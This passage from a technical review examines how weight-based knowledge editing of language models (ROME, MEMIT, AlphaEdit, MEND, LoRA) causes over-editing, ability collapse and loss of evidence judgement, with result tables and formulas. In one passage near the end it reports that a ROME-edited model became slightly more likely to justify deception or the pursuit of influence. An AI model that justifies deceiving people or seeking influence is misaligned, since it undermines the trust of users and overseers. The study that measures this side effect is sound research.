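$L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new fact and its rewordings. The vector $h_t$ is the edited model's state at layer $t$ after a phrase that describes the bridge, and $e_t$ is the original model's state after the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. $L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises changes to the same phrase for three other subjects. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B. CaKE is a method that trains on practice questions written by another language model.

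| Method | Bridge questions | Other subjects, same relation | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no edit | 54 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 42 | 83 |
| CaKE | 27 | 39 | 82 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 66 | 92 |

The last two columns count only questions that the unedited model answered correctly. LEGIBLE used the new facts in two-step answers more often than the unedited model used its own facts, but it lost a third of the facts about other subjects. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of the other facts across the models and types of question, and answered 46% to 53% of the bridge questions. However, it answered only 2% to 12% when the edited fact's subject was a bridge that the question didn't name, as expected of an edit tied to the subject's name.

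### Why over-editing remains

Reasoning in steps helps a model reach the new fact, but it doesn't change which other prompts the edit affects. ROME-edited Qwen3.5 9B scored 65.8 on two-step questions in the chat test. The same edits made it prefer the new object on 67.25% of other questions about the subject, up from 6.33% before editing. A question about Spike Hughes's profession has no intermediate step to write out, so the model answers directly, and the edit may have distorted that answer.

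Ye and colleagues measured this over-editing only by comparing probabilities after plain text. They didn't ask the models the single-step questions in chat format, so their results can't show how often a user would see "Philadelphia" given as a profession. Reasoning aloud could spread such an error, because a model that writes a wrong intermediate answer will treat it as true in the next step.

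## When edits damage abilities and behaviour far from the fact

If a model edited to say that the Louvre is in Rome also puts the Eiffel Tower there, it gets a neighbouring fact wrong. Other edits do wider damage. They may make the model worse at arithmetic or summarizing, or cause it to repeat itself, write nonsense, or change its tone and topic on prompts unrelated to the edited fact.

Neighbourhood tests can miss this kind of damage. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared two edits to GPT-2 XL. It measured general ability with PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday objects, on which guessing scores about 50%.

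| Edit | Specificity | Perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of Motion, Apple to Microsoft | 100% | 6,275 | 54.6% |
| Home of Vanderbilt University, Nashville to Toronto | 0% | 68 | 70.8% |

Perplexity comes from the probabilities the model gives to the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ of ordinary text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

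A perplexity of 68 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1/68, as a geometric mean. The first edit passed the specificity test even though it ruined the model, and the second failed the test without damaging the model's language ability.

### What the 2024 studies found

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested edited models on eight tasks, including arithmetic, dialogue, summarization and sentiment analysis. As ROME edits accumulated in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 7B, scores fluctuated but tended to fall within 10 to 20 edits. A single edit with KN, a method that changes individual neurons linked to a fact, brought LLaMA's scores close to zero on every task.

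*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covered more methods and longer sequences of edits. These are scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. PMET is a locate-then-edit method related to MEMIT.

| Edits | Llama 2 7B, ROME | Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | Llama 2 7B, PMET | Mistral 7B, ROME | Mistral 7B, MEMIT | Mistral 7B, PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
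| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 38.6 | 62.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 0 | 24.6 | 0 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | – | 0 | 0 |

The team concluded that most methods preserve a model's abilities for only a few dozen edits. The limit depends heavily on which method is used on which model. PMET did almost no harm to Llama 2's abilities in 500 edits but destroyed Mistral's within 20. Guessing would score 25%, so a score of zero suggests the model no longer produced a usable answer.

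One arithmetic problem from the study shows the stages of decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer than that in the third, for a total of 366. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 still wrote fluent sentences but calculated 3 × 3 and answered 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it left out the first month and answered 306. Ten KN edits were enough to make it repeat "in the English" over and over. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models returned empty text or random characters.

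Instruction-trained models declined more slowly, as did larger models edited with ROME. Scores on two safety tests, for truthfulness and for recognizing toxic text, also fell after dozens of edits. Some scores rose again at 100 edits, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the model breaking down rather than recovering.

### How weight changes add up

A locate-then-edit method changes a weight matrix that the model uses for every prompt, including arithmetic problems. By the dot-product rule, each edit can also shift the layer's output for unrelated prompts, and these shifts add up over a sequence of edits. If each of 1,000 edits shifts the output for one such prompt by 0.01, the total shift is 10 when all the shifts point in the same direction, but only about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.32$ when their directions are random. Later layers then process the shifted output, so their outputs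 can change too.

Gu and colleagues measured the growth of these changes in the matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL.

| Edits | Weights changed by more than 7.7% | Weights changed by more than 17.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 72.8% | 52.2% |

They conclude that edits change the weights too much and overfit to the new facts. In the figures, the weights moved further as abilities declined, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

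Their remedy, RECT (relative change in weight), discards part of each update. It calculates $\delta_{ij} = |\Delta W_{ij} / W_{ij}|$ for every weight, keeps the changes with the highest $\delta_{ij}$ and sets the rest to zero. A change of 0.1 to a weight of 0.5 ($\delta$ = 20%) therefore takes priority over a change of 0.4 to a weight of 8 ($\delta$ = 5%).

RECT preserved more than 94% of reliability and generalization while keeping only 40% of the weight changes. Keeping a random 40% worked less well, so it matters which changes are kept as well as how many. Over sequences of up to 20 edits, RECT helped with summarization and question answering but helped less with sentiment analysis.

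Gu and colleagues left open whether RECT would work over longer sequences of edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not in a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. After ten edits, average accuracy on mathematics fell by 8.4 points with RECT and by 2.7 points with ROME. After 100 edits, accuracy was close to zero with both.

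### Why one ROME edit could break a model

A single edit can also make a model collapse, which accumulation can't explain. Yang and colleagues found such collapses by applying each CounterFact edit separately to a fresh copy of GPT-J and measuring perplexity on 50 sentences. Most copies had normal perplexity, but in a few it was extremely high. The 30 worst copies scored close to chance on general tasks. In one case, adding the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter made GPT-J write nonsense. ROME also caused collapses in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B.

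*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* traced the problem to a mismatch in ROME's code. ROME's formula for the weight change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - W\bar k)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top \bar k}$$

Here $\bar k$ is the subject's key averaged over several preceding texts, $v_*$ is the new value, and $C$ summarizes keys from ordinary text. The denominator scales the change so that $\bar k$ produces exactly $v_*$. But the published code replaced some occurrences of $\bar k$, including one in the denominator, with $k^u$, the subject's key without preceding text.

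The two keys are usually similar enough for this not to matter. Suppose $C^{-1}\bar k$ and $\bar k$ are both $(1, 0.5)$. Using $\bar k$ in the denominator gives 1.25. Using $k^u = (-0.4, 0.84)$ instead gives $-0.4 + 0.42 = 0.02$, which makes the weight change 62.5 times as large. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token can't receive information from any earlier token, and its internal state in these models is very different from that of later tokens. Placing a few words before the subject makes its key normal. Llama and Mistral models avoid the problem because their software adds a special token at the start of every text, but they also collapsed when the researchers removed that token.

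Using the averaged key everywhere prevented the collapse. For each model, the table covers only the edits that had broken it, and gives the highest perplexity after any of them.

| Model | Perplexity, no edit | Perplexity, ROME | Perplexity, corrected ROME | Reliability, corrected ROME | Reliability, text added before the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 | 5.2 | 100 |
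| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 | 30.6 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 | 18.7 | 91.3 |

The correction protected the model, but most of these edits no longer worked, because a plain question produces the unusual first-token key while the corrected edit responds to the averaged one. Adding random text before the question made the edits work for the exact request, but generalization was still only 17% to 33%. In Llama 2, the subjects of the 21 harmful edits instead ended in a full stop, a pattern left unexplained in the study.

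*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently found the same mismatch and released corrected code. It distinguishes these "disabling edits", which can ruin a model at any point in a sequence, from the gradual decline that comes with many edits. The correction prevents only the sudden collapse. When Yang and colleagues applied the hardest CounterFact edits in sequence, the model collapsed within dozens of edits for nearly every combination of method and model they tested.

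### A theoretical argument against weight edits

In June 2026, Ren and colleagues proposed a more general reason for damage, based on how unevenly a model uses the space of its internal states. They collect a layer's states for $n$ inputs and find the principal directions in which those states vary. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how much they vary along direction $k$, and the typical size of the signal there is $\sigma_k / \sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts the state by $c_k$ along that direction, the relative change is

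$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose an edit causes a shift of 0.01 along each of two directions, and the typical signal is 2 along the first and 0.002 along the second. $R$ is then 0.005 for the first direction and 5 for the second, where the edit's effect is five times as large as the typical signal. The gap between directions can be far larger in real layers. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 75 million times the smallest.

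The argument has three assumptions:

- The singular values are very uneven, with many weak directions.
- Each edit is small enough for a linear approximation of its effect.
- The principal directions stay roughly the same over a short sequence of edits.

If successive edits also push in the same direction, $R$ grows in proportion to their number. The third assumption soon fails in practice, because the weakest directions change quickly during sequential editing. Ren and colleagues argue that this makes the damage worse than their formula predicts.

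However, a large relative change may not matter. The next layer multiplies the whole state by its weights, so a shift of 0.01 in a weak direction has no more effect than the same shift in a strong one, unless those weights amplify the weak direction more. Ren and colleagues accept that a high $R$ indicates a risk but does not prove a loss of ability.

As supporting evidence, they report that the correlation between $R$ and reliability over sequences of edits was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME, and a statistically insignificant −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Even the strong correlations could arise because both $R$ and the damage grow with the number of edits. The team describes its theory as a hypothesis that experiments could refute, and does not rule out better weight edits.

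The practical comparison is more persuasive. Ren and colleagues compared weight edits with SCR, which stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones and puts them in the prompt. They let the models answer freely and had another model judge the answers. These are the results for sequential zsRE edits to the reasoning model:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Specificity | Consequences of the edit |
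|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Specificity here seems to measure correct answers rather than unchanged ones, since the unedited model scores only 15.5. SCR matched that score and was far ahead on every other measure. Unlike a weight edit, it slows down each answer.

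AlphaEdit was the only weight-editing method that largely preserved general ability, with mathematics scores close to the original model's after 100 edits. But after an edit, the reasoning model could give the new answer as its next token and then return to the outdated fact while writing out its reasoning, or invent an explanation to reconcile the old and new facts.

### Judging documents about facts nobody edited

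A model connected to a search tool often receives documents that contradict its stored knowledge. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, September 2026) tested whether edits affect how a model handles such conflicts over unedited facts.

Anand applied 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 174 facts about other subjects, all of which the unedited model knew well. Each fact came with four passages. For the Prado, one might confirm that it is in Madrid, and a second might report a genuine move to Lisbon. A third might falsely state that it is in Lisbon, and a fourth might add an unsupported appeal to authority. For question $q$ and passage $c$, the score compares the alternative answer with the stored one:

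$$M = \log P(\text{Lisbon} \mid q, c) - \log P(\text{Madrid} \mid q, c)$$

If "Lisbon" has a probability of 60% and "Madrid" 20%, $M$ is $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. A value far from zero in either direction means that one answer is much more probable than the other.

With false passages, the spread of $M$ across facts fell by 36% to 38% after two kinds of editing. That alone would be harmless if the model's most confident choices were still its best ones. Anand therefore ranks the choices by confidence and calculates the error rate for the top one, the top two and so on. The average of these error rates is roughly the area under the "risk-coverage curve". Here is an example with four choices:

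| Choices, most confident first | Error rate for the top 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, wrong, right | 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% | 0.15 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% | 0.52 |

Both models are right three times out of four, but the second model's confidence is misleading. A system that answers only when its model is confident would work much worse with the second model.

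Several controls help to separate the effect of editing from other causes:

- Repeating the test without edits gave the same results, so the procedure itself doesn't create a change.
- Random changes of the same size in the same layers show what any disturbance of that size would do.
- Random changes of five strengths show how much misjudgement comes with a general loss of ability.
- Edits with shuffled answers show whether the training procedure alone has the same effect.
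- An unedited model with rescaled confidence allows for a simple change in confidence.

The main results include LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, in a version with cautious settings.

| Change to Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | Perplexity | Spread of $M$, relative to no edit | Rise in the risk-coverage area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Random change of matched size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
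| Cautious LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

LoRA did not change the MMLU score, but the error rate among the most confident quarter of choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Perplexity also tripled, so the edit did damage the model. The strongest random change produced a similar perplexity of 26.0 and raised the area by 0.088, close to LoRA's 0.107, but it also cut MMLU to 37.25.

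MEMIT is better evidence that editing has an effect of its own, because it barely changed perplexity but harmed the model's judgement more than that severe random change did. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its stored answers when given a false passage, while MEMIT made it more likely to accept the passage.

A more aggressive version of LoRA narrowed the spread of $M$ after 100 edits, but edits with shuffled answers narrowed it just as much, so Anand treats the result as a by-product of fine-tuning. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled edits are no longer useful as a control because they destroy the model.

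MEMIT changed five layers, and its effect came from those changes acting together. Any one layer's change did almost nothing alone, but removing one from the set undid about half the effect.

In a test with real retrieval, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after editing with LoRA and to 45.4% after editing with MEMIT. Each question came with one correct, one outdated and one misleading document, so ordinary searches would probably cause fewer errors. LoRA edits also harmed Mistral 7B, but the size of the harm varied more than threefold when the same 1,000 edits were made in a different order.

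### AlphaEdit after 1,000 edits

After editing with AlphaEdit, the model in this study scored 27.5% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. AlphaEdit's effect on the use of evidence therefore can't be separated from a general collapse in the model's abilities. Yet every edit counted as successful, and the neighbourhood scores looked normal. These scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so they can look normal even after a model has lost most of its abilities.

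Methods other than AlphaEdit also failed. On Mistral 7B, MEMIT ended at 24.3% and the aggressive LoRA at 21.3%, although MEMIT had done little harm to Qwen's MMLU score. These results don't establish a ranking of the methods.

Ren and colleagues found that AlphaEdit preserved reasoning, but they used a different model and a tenth as many edits, so Anand's results don't contradict theirs. They also found AlphaEdit sensitive to its settings and to the model's architecture. Anand used the published settings, except for estimating the statistics of ordinary keys from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. MEMIT used the same estimates, but AlphaEdit may depend on them more because its projection is meant to protect those keys.

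### Searching for side effects nobody predicted

Most tests look for kinds of damage that their designers anticipated. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method that compares a model before and after a change and searches for side effects without anyone having to guess beforehand what they might be.

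1. Both models respond to the same prompts, which the researchers have grouped by topic.
2. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and describes how they differ.
3. A second language model receives this description and new responses, one at a time, without knowing which model wrote them. It rates from 0 to 100 how well each fits the description of the original model.
4. A statistical test keeps only descriptions that help to tell the models apart, with a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

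The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random response from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the changed model. Random guessing gives 0.5. To check the search, Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. The search identified the persona in every run, though only about 65% of the prompt groups revealed it.

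They then made ten zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME, the only editing method they examined.

| Prompts | Descriptions tested | Descriptions that passed | Average AUC of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and values | 135 | 41 | 0.63 |
| Sentence openings from Wikipedia | 50 | 37 | 0.71 |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 0.71 |

The edited model often turned open prompts into quizzes or questionnaires, with rating scales, answer keys or instructions to "press 1". It also brought up politics and human rights in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, whatever the topic. When asked to continue sentences about entertainers, it often described them as exiles, political prisoners or victims of assassination. The description of this last behaviour had an AUC of 0.88 on those prompts but only 0.56 on other prompts, so the behaviour depended strongly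 on the prompt.

One of the ten edits named Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where Abel Seyler lived when he died, and another used Tajikistan in a similar way. Pope and colleagues suspect that these facts spread into other topics and that the quizzes come from zsRE's question format. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet, but repeating the edits with different places, or with statements instead of questions, would test them.

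The search also suggested that the edited model was more likely to justify deception or the pursuit of influence. These differences were small, with AUCs of about 0.6 or less. Results on a standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" hardly changed. The findings also depend on the rating model, since two other rating models accepted only about half as many descriptions of the edited model. A control with random weight changes would help show which effects are specific to ROME.

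### Which of these findings apply to editor networks

MEND is the only editor network in these studies, and its results conflict. Gu and colleagues found that larger batches of MEND edits generally lowered scores on ordinary tasks. Li and colleagues' tables show that 1,000 MEND edits barely changed Llama 2's MMLU score (45.7% compared with 45.9%), but in the text they list MEND among the methods that do serious damage. Ren and colleagues found that ten MEND edits reduced the reasoning model's mathematics scores to zero.

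Different models and settings could explain part of this. Li and colleagues also measured general abilities without checking whether the edits had worked. An editor that barely changes the weights would preserve a model's abilities but fail to update its facts. Editor networks do become less effective as earlier edits change the model.

The collapse after one edit depends on ROME's formula, which MEND doesn't use. Ren and colleagues' theory applies to any change in a weight matrix, including one made by an editor network, but their correlations between $R$ and performance don't include MEND. Anand tested no editor networks either. Weaker judgement of evidence also appeared with LoRA, which isn't a locate-then-edit method, so it is plausible for editor networks too. The quizzes and political detours have been observed only with ROME. None of these studies tested MALMEN, RLEdit or HiEdit, the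 editors designed for large batches or long sequences.
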